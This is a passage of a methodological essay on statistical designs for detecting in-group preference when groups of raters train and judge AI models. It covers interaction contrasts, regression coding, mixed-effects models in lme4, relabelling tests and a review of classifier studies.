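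By this standard, the invented table clearly shows in-group preference, because each group scores its own model above the other one. The −0.4 for B's model doesn't count against this, because it reflects B's strictness. Kawecki and Ebert's reasoning also applies well to people choosing a chatbot, who can pick between models but can't change their own strictness.

Kawecki and Ebert did not think the average over the whole table was enough on its own. They drew four hypothetical patterns in which the home cells exceed the others by the same amount, and argued that not all of them support local adaptation. In one case from the ten-point example, both groups preferred A's model although the surplus on the diagonal hadn't changed. Kawecki and Ebert would not call such a pattern local adaptation, because one population does better at both sites.

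Blanquart and colleagues disagreed and recommended comparing all home cells with all others, in a model that also includes the effects of population and site. They showed mathematically that each single-population comparison also includes a difference unrelated to adaptation, which is site quality for home versus away and population quality for local versus foreign. These differences cancel in the average, but they make the individual comparisons vary more, so a test based on that variation misses real adaptation more often.

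They checked this on a simulated species with 100 populations, running a complete transplant experiment on each of 1,000 samples of eight populations. Their recommended test detected the adaptation in 80% of the samples, the local-versus-foreign test in 68% and the home-versus-away test in 9%. The home-versus-away test did badly because the simulated sites differed greatly in quality while the populations differed little. In a study of raters, same-model comparisons would do as badly if groups differed a lot in leniency, and same-judge comparisons would suffer if the models differed a lot in quality.

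Blanquart and colleagues also objected that a rule requiring every population to outperform the others in its home habitat gets harder to satisfy as researchers add populations, so a larger experiment is less likely to detect local adaptation. Kawecki and Ebert had already written that with many populations the rule needs a statistical form. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which question to answer. A researcher needs the own-group term to learn whether a group's feedback makes the model suit that group in particular. If a developer instead wants to decide whether B's members would be better off with their own model, the right measure is B's same-judge comparison, because general quality should count in that decision.

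The choice affects the results for real plants. *Are local plants the best for ecosystem restoration?* compared local and non-local varieties of six species in several gardens. When varieties were compared individually, the local one significantly outgrew all the others in only one species, in two gardens. In three species, at least one non-local variety outgrew the local one in one garden. When results were averaged over the home and away cells for each species, two of the six showed a significant home advantage and the rest showed no significant difference. An analysis of all six species together found that plants growing at home produced significantly more biomass.

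A researcher who wants to look at single models can reduce the distortion from leniency by subtracting each evaluator group's average from its scores. *Local Adaptation Is Highest in Populations With Stable Long‐Term Growth* instead divides each population's fitness by the average for the site before comparing home with away, but subtraction makes more sense for rating scales because they have no natural zero. A's members average 5.3, so their scores become +0.3 for A's model and −0.3 for B's. B's members average 4.5, so their scores become −0.1 for A's model and +0.1 for B's. Each model now scores 0.4 higher with its own group than with the other group.

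Both groups of biologists warn against testing for adaptation with only two populations. Any two populations differ, as do any two sites, and some of these differences will interact by chance. In a table with four cells, any such interaction appears as a difference between the diagonal cells and the other two. The same could happen with raters. Suppose a quirk of training makes A's model wordier than B's, and A's members happen to be more patient readers. The table would show an in-group preference even though A's raters never rewarded long answers.

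Kawecki and Ebert describe a way around this for researchers who care about two particular types of habitat, such as clean and contaminated soil. The researchers test several populations from each type in both types. Training runs with separate panels of raters serve the same purpose here. They are especially important in a study with only two groups, though they can't show whether other pairs of groups would behave the same way.

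When more populations are available, the table doesn't have to be complete. Blanquart and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of cells, testing many populations at home and at two other sites each is better than testing fewer populations everywhere. Thirty-six cells cover six groups completely, or twelve in this reduced form. The simple subtraction still works as long as every row and every column contains one diagonal cell and two others. However, adding groups costs more with AI models than with seeds, because each group needs its own trainers and training runs.

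### Three or more groups

The equation stays the same with more groups if the researcher assumes that they all share one own-group term. After accounting for the two main effects and the shared term, a table with three groups now has three independent pieces of information left over, and a table with six groups has 24. Researchers can use this leftover variation to judge whether the diagonal stands out, as part of the testing covered in the next section.

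A shared term may be a poor summary if some groups prefer their own models and others don't. With three or more groups, the researcher can estimate a separate term for each group by predicting each diagonal cell from the off-diagonal cells. A positive term means the group rates its own model higher than the group's general leniency and the model's general quality would predict.

These separate terms are easy to misread when some groups have similar tastes. Suppose a study recruits British, Australian and Japanese raters and gets these invented results:

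| | Judged by British | Judged by Australians | Judged by Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on British feedback | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Trained on Australian feedback | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Trained on Japanese feedback | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The diagonal averages 5.0 and the other cells 4.2, so the shared own-group term is 0.8. One explanation is that the models are equally good, the groups are equally strict, and each group gives its own model an extra point. In this explanation, the British and the Australians also give each other's models an extra 0.6.

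Giving each group its own term leads to a different account. To predict the Japanese diagonal cell, the researcher adds the British score for the Japanese model (4.0) to the Japanese score for the Australian model (4.0) and subtracts the British score for the Australian model (4.6). The prediction is 3.4 and the actual score is 5.0, so the Japanese term is 1.6. The same method gives 0.4 for both the British and the Australians. It looks as though the Japanese raters are four times as attached to their own model as the other groups are to theirs, the Japanese model is worse than the others, and the Japanese judges are stricter.

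Both accounts reproduce all nine scores exactly, so the data can't show which is right. With three groups, mutual liking between two of them always produces the same pattern of scores as a strong in-group preference in the third. With four or more groups, a researcher can estimate both separate own-group terms and the closeness of one pair.

A researcher who expects two groups to be close can add a term for that pair to the equation. In the example, this raises the shared own-group term from 0.8 to 1.0, because the two high British-Australian cells no longer count as ordinary off-diagonal cells. Żatuchin added such a term for AI judges from the same company or model family. In one published table of four models, it raised the own-model term from 0.148 to 0.203.

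Blanquart and colleagues suggest dividing the cells by whether a population is at home, at another site of the same type, or at a site of a different type. For the British model, British evaluators give 5.0, Australians 4.6 and the unrelated group 4.0. Of the one-point difference between the British and unrelated groups, 0.6 comes from whatever the British and Australians have in common, perhaps the language, and 0.4 is specific to the British. Researchers can make a similar division by distance, separating near groups from far ones.

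With six groups, some of the 15 pairs will look close by chance, so the researcher should name the related pairs before seeing the scores. *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (Schad, Vasishth and colleagues, 2018), a tutorial on testing particular comparisons in regression, likewise recommends choosing comparisons before the averages are known.

### How coding changes the reported number

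In practice, most researchers get these numbers from regression software, which needs the groups as numbers. With two groups, a common method is to code group A as +0.5 and group B as −0.5, once for the trainers and once for the evaluators, and to multiply the two codes. Another method is to add a same-group indicator, a variable that is 1 when trainer and evaluator come from the same group and 0 otherwise. For the invented seven-point table, the results depend on the method:

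| Coding | Off the diagonal | On the diagonal | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of +0.5 and −0.5 codes | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.8 |
| Same-group indicator | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Product of +1 and −1 codes | −1 | +1 | 0.2 |

A regression coefficient is the change in the score when its variable rises by one. The average score is always 0.4 higher on the diagonal than in the other cells. The product of the half-point codes is 0.5 higher on the diagonal, so its coefficient is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8, which is the interaction contrast. The same-group indicator is 1 higher, so its coefficient is 0.4, the own-group term. With codes of +1 and −1, the product is 2 higher, so its coefficient is 0.2, half the own-group term.

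Two studies with identical tables can report interaction coefficients of 0.8 and 0.4 if they code the groups differently, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the first found twice as much in-group preference. Schad and colleagues give an example with four averages of 10, 20, 10 and 40. The interaction coefficient is 20 when they code the levels as 0 and 1, and 5 when they code them as +1 and −1. The test statistic is 2.24 both times, so the strength of the evidence is the same.

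The statistical program R codes groups as 0 and 1 by default. With two groups, this also gives the interaction contrast, 0.8, but it changes the meaning of the other coefficients. If A is 0 and B is 1, the trainer-group coefficient is −0.6, the difference between the two models as rated by A's members alone, whereas the average difference is −0.2. The evaluator-group coefficient is −1.2, the difference between the two groups' scores for A's model alone, whereas the average difference in leniency is −0.8. These coefficients are a same-judge and a same-model comparison with the signs reversed, so a researcher who takes them for main effects misreads them. In Schad and colleagues' example, a factor with an average effect of 10 gets a coefficient of exactly 0 for this reason.

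R also puts categories in alphabetical order by default. If a data file labels the trainers "men" and "women" but the evaluators "female" and "male", men come first among the trainers and second among the evaluators. The product then has the wrong sign, and an in-group preference looks like a preference for the other group's model.

With three or more groups, a single product of two codes no longer captures the diagonal, but the same-group indicator still does. Its coefficient is the own-group term for any number of groups. The regression should also include the trainer and evaluator groups, even though their effects cancel in a complete table. When Schad and colleagues left one main effect out of a balanced example, the estimates of interest didn't change, but they became less certain because the unexplained spread in the data rose from 10 to 14.6. In a table with gaps or unequal cells,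 leaving out the main effects can change the own-group term.

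## Mixed-effects models for evaluators, training runs and prompts

An ordinary regression on individual judgements gives the right own-group term for a complete, balanced table, but it can badly overstate how certain that term is because it treats every judgement as independent evidence.

Suppose a study has two groups, four training runs per trainer group and 50 evaluators per evaluator group. Each evaluator rates all eight models' answers to ten prompts drawn at random from a pool of 40. The study collects 8,000 judgements, but they involve 100 people, 40 prompts and only eight models. If one of group A's models happens to pick up a habit that A's members enjoy, it affects all 500 of their judgements of that model. Collecting another 8,000 judgements from the same people about the same models wouldn't average this out.

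### Samples of people judging samples of things

Herbert Clark described this problem in 1973 in psycholinguistic studies that compared kinds of words, and called it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Suppose a researcher times people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs and finds that the verbs take longer. With enough readers, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. But the 20 verbs may include a few awkward ones, and another researcher with 20 other verbs might find no difference. The analysis therefore has to treat the words as a sample, as it does the readers. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, wrote that Clark's critique had a profound effect on how researchers in the field analysed their data.

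For years, researchers usually ran two tests, one using each person's average score across the words and the other using each word's average score across the people. Each test accounts for the sampling of either people or words and ignores the other. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect and found that, in extreme cases, either test could produce false positives at least ten times as often as it should.

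Judd, Westfall and Kenny brought the argument to social psychology in 2012. Their 2017 review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, sets out the possible designs and the right analysis for each. In one example, people judge photographs of White and Black faces. Every participant sees every face, but each face belongs to only one category, so a difference between the categories may come from the particular faces in the study. Training runs are like the faces, because every evaluator can judge every run but each run belongs to only one trainer group.

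### Nested and crossed units

A unit is nested in a grouping if it belongs to only one of the groups, and crossed with it if it meets all of them. The study has three kinds of unit:

| Unit | Relation to trainer groups | Relation to evaluator groups |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Nested: one group's feedback trained it | Crossed: every group judges it |
| Evaluator | Crossed: judges every group's models | Nested: belongs to one group |
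| Prompt | Crossed: every group's models answer it | Crossed: every group judges the answers |

Runs, evaluators and prompts are also crossed with one another. In the example, each evaluator sees only a quarter of the prompts, so not every combination occurs. This is not a problem as long as prompts are assigned to evaluators at random and all eight models answer each one.

### The full model

A mixed-effects model is a regression with two kinds of term. Fixed effects are the quantities the researcher wants to know, such as the difference between two trainer groups. Random effects describe how the sampled units vary around them. With group A coded as +0.5 and group B as −0.5, once for the trainer group (T) and once for the evaluator group (E), the model for one judgement is:

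score = b0 + b1·T + b2·E + b3·T·E
 + r0 + r1·E (this run)
 + e0 + e1·T (this evaluator)
 + p0 + p1·T + p2·E + p3·T·E (this prompt)
 + error

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b0 | The average of the four cells |
| b1 | How much better A's models are than B's, averaged over both evaluator groups |
| b2 | How much more lenient A's members are than B's |
| b3 | The interaction contrast, which is twice the own-group term |
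| r0 | How good this run is compared with other runs of its trainer group |
| r1 | How much more this run appeals to A's members than to B's, compared with other runs of its trainer group |
| e0 | How lenient this person is compared with others in the same group |
| e1 | How much more this person favours A's models than others in the same group do |
| p0 | How high the answers to this prompt score in general |
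| p1 | How far the lead of A's models on this prompt departs from the average |
| p2 | How far the gap in leniency on this prompt departs from the average |
| p3 | How far the interaction contrast on this prompt departs from the average |
| Error | Everything else, such as a moment's inattention |

The terms r0, e0 and p0 are random intercepts, which raise or lower all of a unit's scores together. The others (r1, e1, p1, p2 and p3) are random slopes, which describe how a difference between groups changes from one unit to the next. The software models the values of each random term as following a bell curve around zero and estimates the curve's width.

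In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical program R, the whole model fits on one line:

`score ~ T*E + (1 + E | run) + (1 + T | evaluator) + (1 + T*E | prompt)`

`T*E` is shorthand for both main effects and their product. In each bracket, the unit is to the right of the bar and what varies between units is to the left, with 1 for the intercept. Runs get no slope for T because a run that belongs to one trainer group can't show a difference between trainer groups, and evaluators get no slope for E for the same reason. The formula also lets a unit's intercept and slopes correlate, since lenient evaluators could have stronger leanings.

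Judd and colleagues point out that the data file needs one row per judgement, where older methods used one row per person. Every run also needs its own label. If the file numbers the runs 1 to 4 within each trainer group, lme4 will treat A's run 1 and B's run 1 as the same model. Judd and colleagues also warn that coding the groups 0 and 1 would change the random intercepts, which would then describe only the units' scores in the group coded 0.

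When each evaluator reads several answers from every run, adding `(1 | evaluator:run)` can account for an evaluator's stable liking for one particular model. This is the relationship effect in the social relations model.

### Which differences cancel

In-group preference is a difference between differences, so many of these terms drop out of it. To see how, take the seven-point table from the previous section and split each row into four invented runs:

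| Run | Judged by group A | Judged by group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| A2 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| A3 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| A4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Average of A's runs | 5.6 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| B1 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| B2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| B3 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| B4 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Average of B's runs | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

The interaction contrast is the difference between the two average gaps, 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. A1 is a much better model than A2, but this doesn't affect the contrast. If A1 had been one point better, both its scores would have risen by one and its gap would have stayed at 1.5, so the run intercept r0 cancels. The term r1 does not cancel, and it is why A1's gap is 1.5 while A2's is 0.9. Both models learned from members of group A, but A1 is more specifically suited to A's members than A2 is.

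A strict evaluator gives low scores to both A's models and B's models, so this effect, e0, also cancels when the analyst subtracts one set of scores from the other. Evaluators in the same group also differ in how much they favour A's models, and this difference, e1, remains. For prompts, only p3 remains, provided that each prompt is equally common in all four cells.

The uncertainty of the in-group preference therefore depends mainly on how much runs from the same trainer group vary in how much more they appeal to A than to B, and how much members of the same evaluator group differ in taste. In the example, the spread of the eight gaps gives the contrast a standard error of 0.17. If individual scores typically differ from their cell's average by 1.5 points, an ordinary regression on the 8,000 judgements would give a standard error of about 0.07.

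Even a standard error of 0.17 is too small, because it ignores the variation from sampling the 100 evaluators. If people within a group differ by about 0.8 points in how much they favor A's models, the standard error rises to about 0.23. The mixed model accounts for variation among both runs and evaluators, and the size of each determines how many runs and evaluators a future study needs.

The intercepts also matter when comparing the overall quality of the two trainer groups' models. A's runs average 5.0 and B's 4.8, but individual runs range from 4.3 to 5.55, so the 0.2-point lead has a standard error of 0.32. These eight models therefore give almost no evidence about which group's models are better overall, even though they can give good evidence of in-group preference.

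### How many slopes to include

Leaving out the slopes can greatly inflate the false-positive rate. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated experiments with no true interaction, in which 24 units each belonged to one of two groups and were observed under two conditions. Models with only random intercepts produced a false positive in 17% of experiments when each unit gave four observations per condition, and in 40% when it gave sixteen. With the right slope, the rate was about 6%, close to the intended 5%. More observations per unit made the problem worse, which is a concern for rater studies like the example above, where each run receives 500 judgements from each evaluator group.

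Barr wrote the paper to correct a rule that he and his colleagues had published shortly before. Under that rule, an interaction needs a random slope only if all its factors vary within the unit, so an analyst might give runs no slope at all, since the trainer group never varies within a run. Under the new rule, the model needs a slope for whichever of the interacting factors vary within the unit. The lme4 formula above follows this rule, with slopes on E for runs, on T for evaluators, and on the product of the two for prompts.

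There is less agreement about the remaining slopes. Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily argued in *Keep it maximal* (2013) that researchers testing a hypothesis fixed in advance should include every random slope the design allows, and simplify the model only if the software fails to find a stable solution. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues objected in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) that this protection against false positives makes real effects harder to find.

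Matuschek and colleagues simulated 50 people responding to 20 items under two conditions. When neither people nor items really varied in their response to the condition, the maximal model detected a true effect in 36% of samples, while a model with intercepts only detected it in 46%. The maximal model's false-positive rate was 3%, below the intended 5%. They recommended starting with the maximal model and removing terms until removing another would make the fit clearly worse. When the true slopes were small, this procedure detected true effects more often than the maximal model did, and its false-positive rate never rose much above the maximal model's highest rate.

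Barr and his co-authors distrusted this kind of selection because researchers might, even unintentionally, settle on the model that makes their result significant. Matuschek and colleagues replied that the choice should depend on the fit of the random effects and never on the result of interest, and that researchers should publish their data and code so that others can check the choice. They also noted that in a balanced design the choice affects the uncertainty of the estimate but not the estimate itself.

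In practice, the random effects a study includes often depend on which models the software can fit. *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* (2026) compared English and Mandarin speakers under two conditions, which gives the same structure as evaluators from two groups judging two kinds of model. Its maximal model, with by-participant slopes for condition and by-item slopes for condition, language and their interaction, did not converge. Its rule for such cases was to simplify the item effects first. *ManyBabies 3* (2026), a study of infants in many laboratories, began with a nearly maximal model and removed the theoretically less important terms first. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals* (2026) had only 24 items per condition and ended up with only random intercepts.

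In a crossed study of raters, I think the slopes for runs and evaluators should stay in the model whatever the fit suggests. With eight runs, a test of whether the run slope improves the fit will often miss a slope that matters, and an analyst who then removes it will be treating 500 judgements of one model as 500 independent observations. If the software has trouble fitting the model, the correlations and the smaller prompt slopes are better candidates for removal. Barr's simulations support this order. In a design with two factors that both varied within the unit, including only the slope for their interaction kept false positives near 6%. Including both separate slopes but omitting the interaction slope gave 24%, slightly worse than including no slopes at all.

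A study with few training runs also needs a stricter threshold for significance. Eight runs split into two groups leave six degrees of freedom for estimating how much runs vary, so a difference must be about 2.45 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 1.96 in a large sample. R packages such as lmerTest make this kind of adjustment.

### One run per group, and groups as a sample

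With only one run per trainer group, the analyst can't estimate the run terms. Suppose a study had trained only A1 and B1 from the table above. The contrast would be 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 instead of 0.8, and the analyst couldn't tell from the data that these two runs were unusual. More evaluators and prompts would only give a more precise estimate of the difference between these two models.

Having only one training run per trainer group is a much more serious problem than having only one judgement per person for each group's models, because it leaves no other runs in the group to compare. With one judgement per person, the analyst can't separate a person's taste from momentary noise. But as Judd and colleagues explain, both then become part of the error term, and the test remains valid because there are still many people to compare.

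Ali and colleagues repeated their training on seven base models and combined the results with a random-effects meta-analysis, which includes the variation between base models in the uncertainty. Their result is therefore less likely to depend on one base model's quirks. But all seven were trained on ratings from the same people, so the variation between them doesn't measure how the results would change with other women or other conservatives as raters.

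The full model treats the groups themselves as fixed, which means that its conclusions apply to these particular groups. This suits a study of women and men, or of two countries that a company serves. A researcher with 20 countries may want to know whether people in general prefer models trained by their compatriots. The countries are then a sample, and the analyst can give them random effects as well:

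`score ~ same + (1 | trainer_group) + (1 | evaluator_group) + (1 | trainer_group:evaluator_group) + ...`

`same` is the same-group indicator, and the dots stand for the terms for runs, evaluators and prompts. The third bracket allows for the possibility that evaluators from two countries may rate each other's models unusually high or low. An own-group term then has to be large relative to the ordinary variation between pairs of countries as well as the noise in individual judgements.

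Two or three groups are too few to estimate how much groups vary. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal and colleagues included a random intercept for country in their overall analysis, although their evaluators came from only three countries. As a sensible check, they also fitted the model without it and got similar results. When analysing individual countries, they treated country as a fixed effect.

### Choices and ordered ratings

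The formula so far assumes scores that an analyst can reasonably average. If evaluators give yes-or-no verdicts, such as acceptable or not acceptable, the analyst can use mixed-effects logistic regression. It keeps the same right-hand side but predicts the log-odds of a yes, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a yes to the probability of a no.

Head-to-head choices need a different formula. Each judgement now involves one of A's models and one of B's, so there is no trainer group left to compare:

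`chose_A ~ E + (1 + E | run_A) + (1 + E | run_B) + (1 | evaluator) + (1 + E | prompt)`

In-group preference is now the coefficient of E, the difference between the two evaluator groups in how readily they choose A's model. The evaluator's intercept now represents that person's leaning towards A's models. Unlike leniency, which it represented before, this leaning does not cancel, so an analyst who drops the intercept as a nuisance term will overstate the certainty of the result.

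Agarwal and colleagues used a formula of this kind to model evaluators' choices between a country's own model and a baseline: `chosen_ours ~ country + (1 | participant) + (1 | question)`. It accounts for differences between participants and between questions, but not for questions on which the tuned model does well in India and badly in Japan. It also has no term for training runs. The researchers picked the 36 questions on which automated scores for the two models differed most, so the random effect for questions may not apply to ordinary questions.

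The size of an interaction can depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or log-odds. Choice rates of 60% and 40% differ by 20 percentage points, as do 75% and 55%, and 95% and 75%. In log-odds, the first two differences are similar (0.81 and 0.90), but the third is about twice as large (1.85). An in-group preference can therefore look constant on one scale and variable on the other, especially when one model wins nearly every time. Converting the fitted log-odds back into percentages lets readers see the preference on both scales.

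Ratings from one to five call for a cumulative link model, which treats the answers as ordered categories. It assumes that each evaluator has a continuous opinion and that four thresholds cut this opinion into five answers:

log-odds of a rating above k = predicted opinion − threshold k

The thresholds needn't be evenly spaced, so the step from 4 to 5 can be harder than the step from 3 to 4. Ali and colleagues used this model for their participants' ratings, with fixed effects for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity and random intercepts for the participant and the item. Percentages from such a model normally describe odds, so the finding that men rated answers as 18% less toxic probably means that their odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower, not that their average score was 18% lower.

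A standard ordinal model uses the same thresholds for everyone, so it doesn't remove the false preference that arises when one evaluator group uses the full scale and another stays near the middle. To correct this, the analyst has to let the thresholds, or the spread of opinions, differ between groups.

### Evaluators who belong to several groups

The model gives each evaluator one group, but a person can be young, Hispanic and a Democrat all at once. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, faced this problem in HUMAINE, an evaluation run by the recruitment company Prolific. They had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 existing chatbots in pairs. HUMAINE has no trainer groups, but its method for handling evaluators also applies to a crossed design.

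Each chatbot has a general skill, plus an adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and political group. For a given evaluator, the advantage of chatbot i over chatbot j is:

advantage = (skill of i − skill of j) + (adjustments for i − adjustments for j) / √3

For each chatbot, the model adds three adjustments, one each for the evaluator's age, ethnicity and politics, and divides the sum by √3 to keep it on the same scale as a single adjustment. If an evaluator gives two ethnicities, the model averages their adjustments. If a trait is unknown, its adjustment is zero.

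The advantage, h, then determines the probabilities of the three verdicts. A win for i has weight e^h, a win for j has weight e^(−h), and a tie has a fixed weight that the model estimates for each question. The probability of each verdict is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. For example, with an advantage of 0.5 and a tie weight of 0.3, i wins 65% of the time, j wins 24% and the rest are ties.

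The adjustments are hierarchical, meaning that the model also estimates how large adjustments for age, ethnicity or politics tend to be. If age groups mostly agree, the model pulls an unusual adjustment for one age group towards zero, and more strongly when that group has little data. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It protects against reading too much into small groups, but it can also hide a real difference in a group with few members.

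The method can separate the effects of overlapping traits. If young people prefer a chatbot and most Democrats in the sample are young, a simple comparison by party would show a preference among Democrats. Because the model estimates the effects of all three traits together, it can attribute the preference to age, as long as the sample also contains older Democrats and young Republicans.

The model assumes that the effects of traits add up, so it makes no adjustment for being both young and Black beyond the separate adjustments for each. Its equations also include no term for the individual, although people could take part several times, so the reported certainty may be too high. The tie weight is the same for everybody, although Petrova and colleagues found that ties on the overall verdict rose from 9.7% among people under 35 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over.

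In a crossed study, the analyst could replace the single same-group indicator with one for each trait. A young Democrat who judges a model trained by older Democrats would count as the same in politics and different in age. This requires trainer groups that vary on both traits. If all the Democratic trainers were young and all the Republican trainers old, the analyst couldn't separate the two effects, no matter how varied the evaluators were.

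### Testing cells instead of judgements

Żatuchin's re-analysis of AI judges shows how much the choice of unit of analysis can change a conclusion. It uses data from a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, in which five language models wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. The same models then chose between these descriptions and ones written by people. The results form three five-by-five tables, one for each type of item, and each cell gives the share of choices that went to the model-written text. If a model favours its own writing, its share will be higher on the diagonal, where it judges its own text, so the own-model term works like an own-group term.

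In the main analysis, Żatuchin tested the cell averages and got a p-value of 0.14, which is weak evidence at best. To show the result of analysing individual judgements instead, Żatuchin also ran a logistic regression on all of them, about 21,800. The regression accounted for repeated items, but not for anything shared by all the judgements in a cell. The own-model term was 3.9 standard errors above zero, which would normally count as very strong evidence.

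The test on cell averages, an exact relabelling test, makes no assumptions about bell curves. It starts from the idea that, if own-model preference doesn't exist, it shouldn't matter which column counts as a row's own. The analyst therefore tries every way of matching columns to rows, computes the own-group term each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the real one. Here is the full test for the invented British, Australian and Japanese table from the previous section:

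| Evaluators treated as "own" for the British, Australian and Japanese models | Own-group term |
|---|---|
| British, Australian, Japanese (the real matching) | 0.8 |
| Australian, British, Japanese | 0.4 |
| British, Japanese, Australian | −0.2 |
| Japanese, Australian, British | −0.2 |
| Australian, Japanese, British | −0.4 |
| Japanese, British, Australian | −0.4 |

Only the real matching reaches 0.8, so the one-sided p-value is 1/6. With five models there are 120 matchings. In the three tables combined, the real matching gave an own-model term of 1.9 percentage points, and 17 of the 120 gave a term at least that large.

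The two results differ so much because the cells varied about four times as much as they would if every judgement were independent. Żatuchin could trace part of this variation because Laurito and colleagues had run some cells more than once. In one such cell, GPT-3.5 judged film summaries written by GPT-4. The share of choices favouring the model-written text was 54%, 66% and 70% in three runs, while invalid answers rose from 22 to 142. Whatever changed between those runs affected hundreds of judgements together.

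Four times the variance means twice the standard error, which would reduce the 3.9 to about 2. The rest of the gap probably comes from weighting. More than half the judgements were about films, where the own-model term was largest, while the test on cells weighted the three tables equally.

Żatuchin, the sole author, runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. The paper declares this interest, and the underlying counts are public. The test doesn't rule out a small preference, which Żatuchin puts at no more than about four percentage points. The judges were also language models, so the result doesn't show how people judge. The lesson about units also applies to studies of people. A mixed model with a random effect for each pairing of writer and judge would have accounted for the shared variation, just as the slopes for runs and evaluators do in a study of people.

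The relabelling test has a hard limit when there are few groups. With k groups there are k! matchings (k × (k − 1) × ... × 1), and the p-value can't be smaller than one divided by that number:

| Groups | Matchings | Smallest possible one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.001 |

With two or three groups, even a perfect diagonal can't reach the usual 5% significance level, and with four, only the most extreme result can. Żatuchin got that result when applying the test to an older table of four models, where the real matching gave the largest term of all 24 possible matchings.

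Researchers with two groups and several training runs can relabel the runs instead. In the table of eight runs, the gap between the two evaluator groups' scores was larger for each of A's runs than for any of B's. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two sets of four, and the real division gives the largest contrast, so the one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. This test still treats the 100 evaluators as fixed. The smallest possible p-value is 0.05 with three runs per group, which allow 20 divisions, and is again 0.5 with one run per group.

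## What crossed and partly crossed studies have found

Three studies between 2017 and 2024 tested every pairing of trainer group and evaluator group, all using classifiers that sort online comments into acceptable and unacceptable. They found little in-group preference. A classifier trained on one group's labels predicted other groups' labels about as well as that group's own. Two newer studies trained language models for different groups, but neither had people from every group evaluate every model.

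### Three sets of comment classifiers

The oldest table dates from 2017, when Binns and colleagues trained classifiers on women's and men's ratings of Wikipedia comments. Each cell shows what share of the comments that an evaluator group considered toxic the classifiers caught:

| | Tested on women's labels | Tested on men's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on women's labels | 43% | 47% |
| Trained on men's labels | 42% | 46% |

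The diagonal cells, 43% and 46%, average 44.5%, as do the other two cells, so the own-group term is zero. Because the published rates are rounded, the exact value could be up to one point above or below zero. The women's classifiers caught one point more of the toxic comments than the men's did, whether men or women had labelled the test comments. Both sets of classifiers caught four points more of the comments that men considered toxic than of those that women considered toxic.

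Both sets of classifiers gave a weight to each word or pair of words, and the most offensive terms tended to carry more weight in the men's classifiers. Men had also rated the comments as slightly more toxic on average. Even so, neither set was especially good at predicting its own group's ratings.

Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators’ Demographic Characteristics*, extended the method to first language, age and education. They used labels from the same Wikipedia project, but for a different question, whether a comment contained a personal attack. For each trait, they kept only comments that at least six people from each group had labelled. This left 2,547 comments for first language, the fewest, and 8,478 for age, the most.

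Al Kuwatly and colleagues trained all the classifiers for a trait on the same comments. Each comment's label came from six randomly chosen members of one group or, for a mixed classifier, from three members of each group. They trained 20 classifiers per group and redrew the annotators each time. If a comment had exactly six annotators from a group, every draw of six was the same, which limited how much the raters varied.

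They scored the classifiers with F1, which is high only if a classifier catches most of the attacks and most of the comments it flags are attacks. F1 runs from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100 points.

In 2024, Lerner and colleagues asked raters whether a moderator should treat two similar comments alike, and trained separate classifiers for groups of raters defined by gender, race, age and politics. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of "treat alike" labels and the share of "treat differently" labels that a classifier predicted correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

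None of the three papers reports an own-group term. The values below come from arithmetic on the published averages, in points on each study's own scale:

| Labels and trait | Trainer group with better classifiers | Evaluator group easier to predict | Own-group term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (2017), gender | Women, by 1 | Men, by 4 | 0 |
| Personal attacks (2020), gender | Equal | Women, by 0.9 | +0.4 |
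| Personal attacks (2020), first language | Native English speakers, by 3.9 | Non-native speakers, by 1.1 | +0.7 |
| Personal attacks (2020), age | Over 30, by 2.1 | Under 30, by 0.4 | +1.6 |
| Personal attacks (2020), education | High school or less, by 3.85 | High school or less, by 1.65 | +0.75 |
| Equal treatment (2024), gender | Women, by 0.1 | Women, by 2.1 | −0.8 |
| Equal treatment (2024), race | White, by 5.6 | White, by 5.3 | +2.8 |
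| Equal treatment (2024), age | Under 38, by 4.65 | 38 or over, by 3.25 | +0.85 |
| Equal treatment (2024), politics | Republicans, by 1.0 over independents | Independents, by 5.6 over Democrats | −0.4 |

With two groups, each of the three numbers in each row compares one half of the table with the other, so their sizes are comparable. In every row, at least one main effect is larger than the own-group term. Six of the nine terms are positive, two are negative and one is zero.

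### Whose classifiers predict a group best

The nine tables contain 19 evaluator groups. For nine of those groups, the group's own classifiers predicted its labels best. We would also expect nine if every classifier in a table had been equally likely to come first. This is a crude count, because the same annotators appear in several tables and a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. But it gives no sign that a group's own classifiers usually predicted its labels better than other classifiers did.

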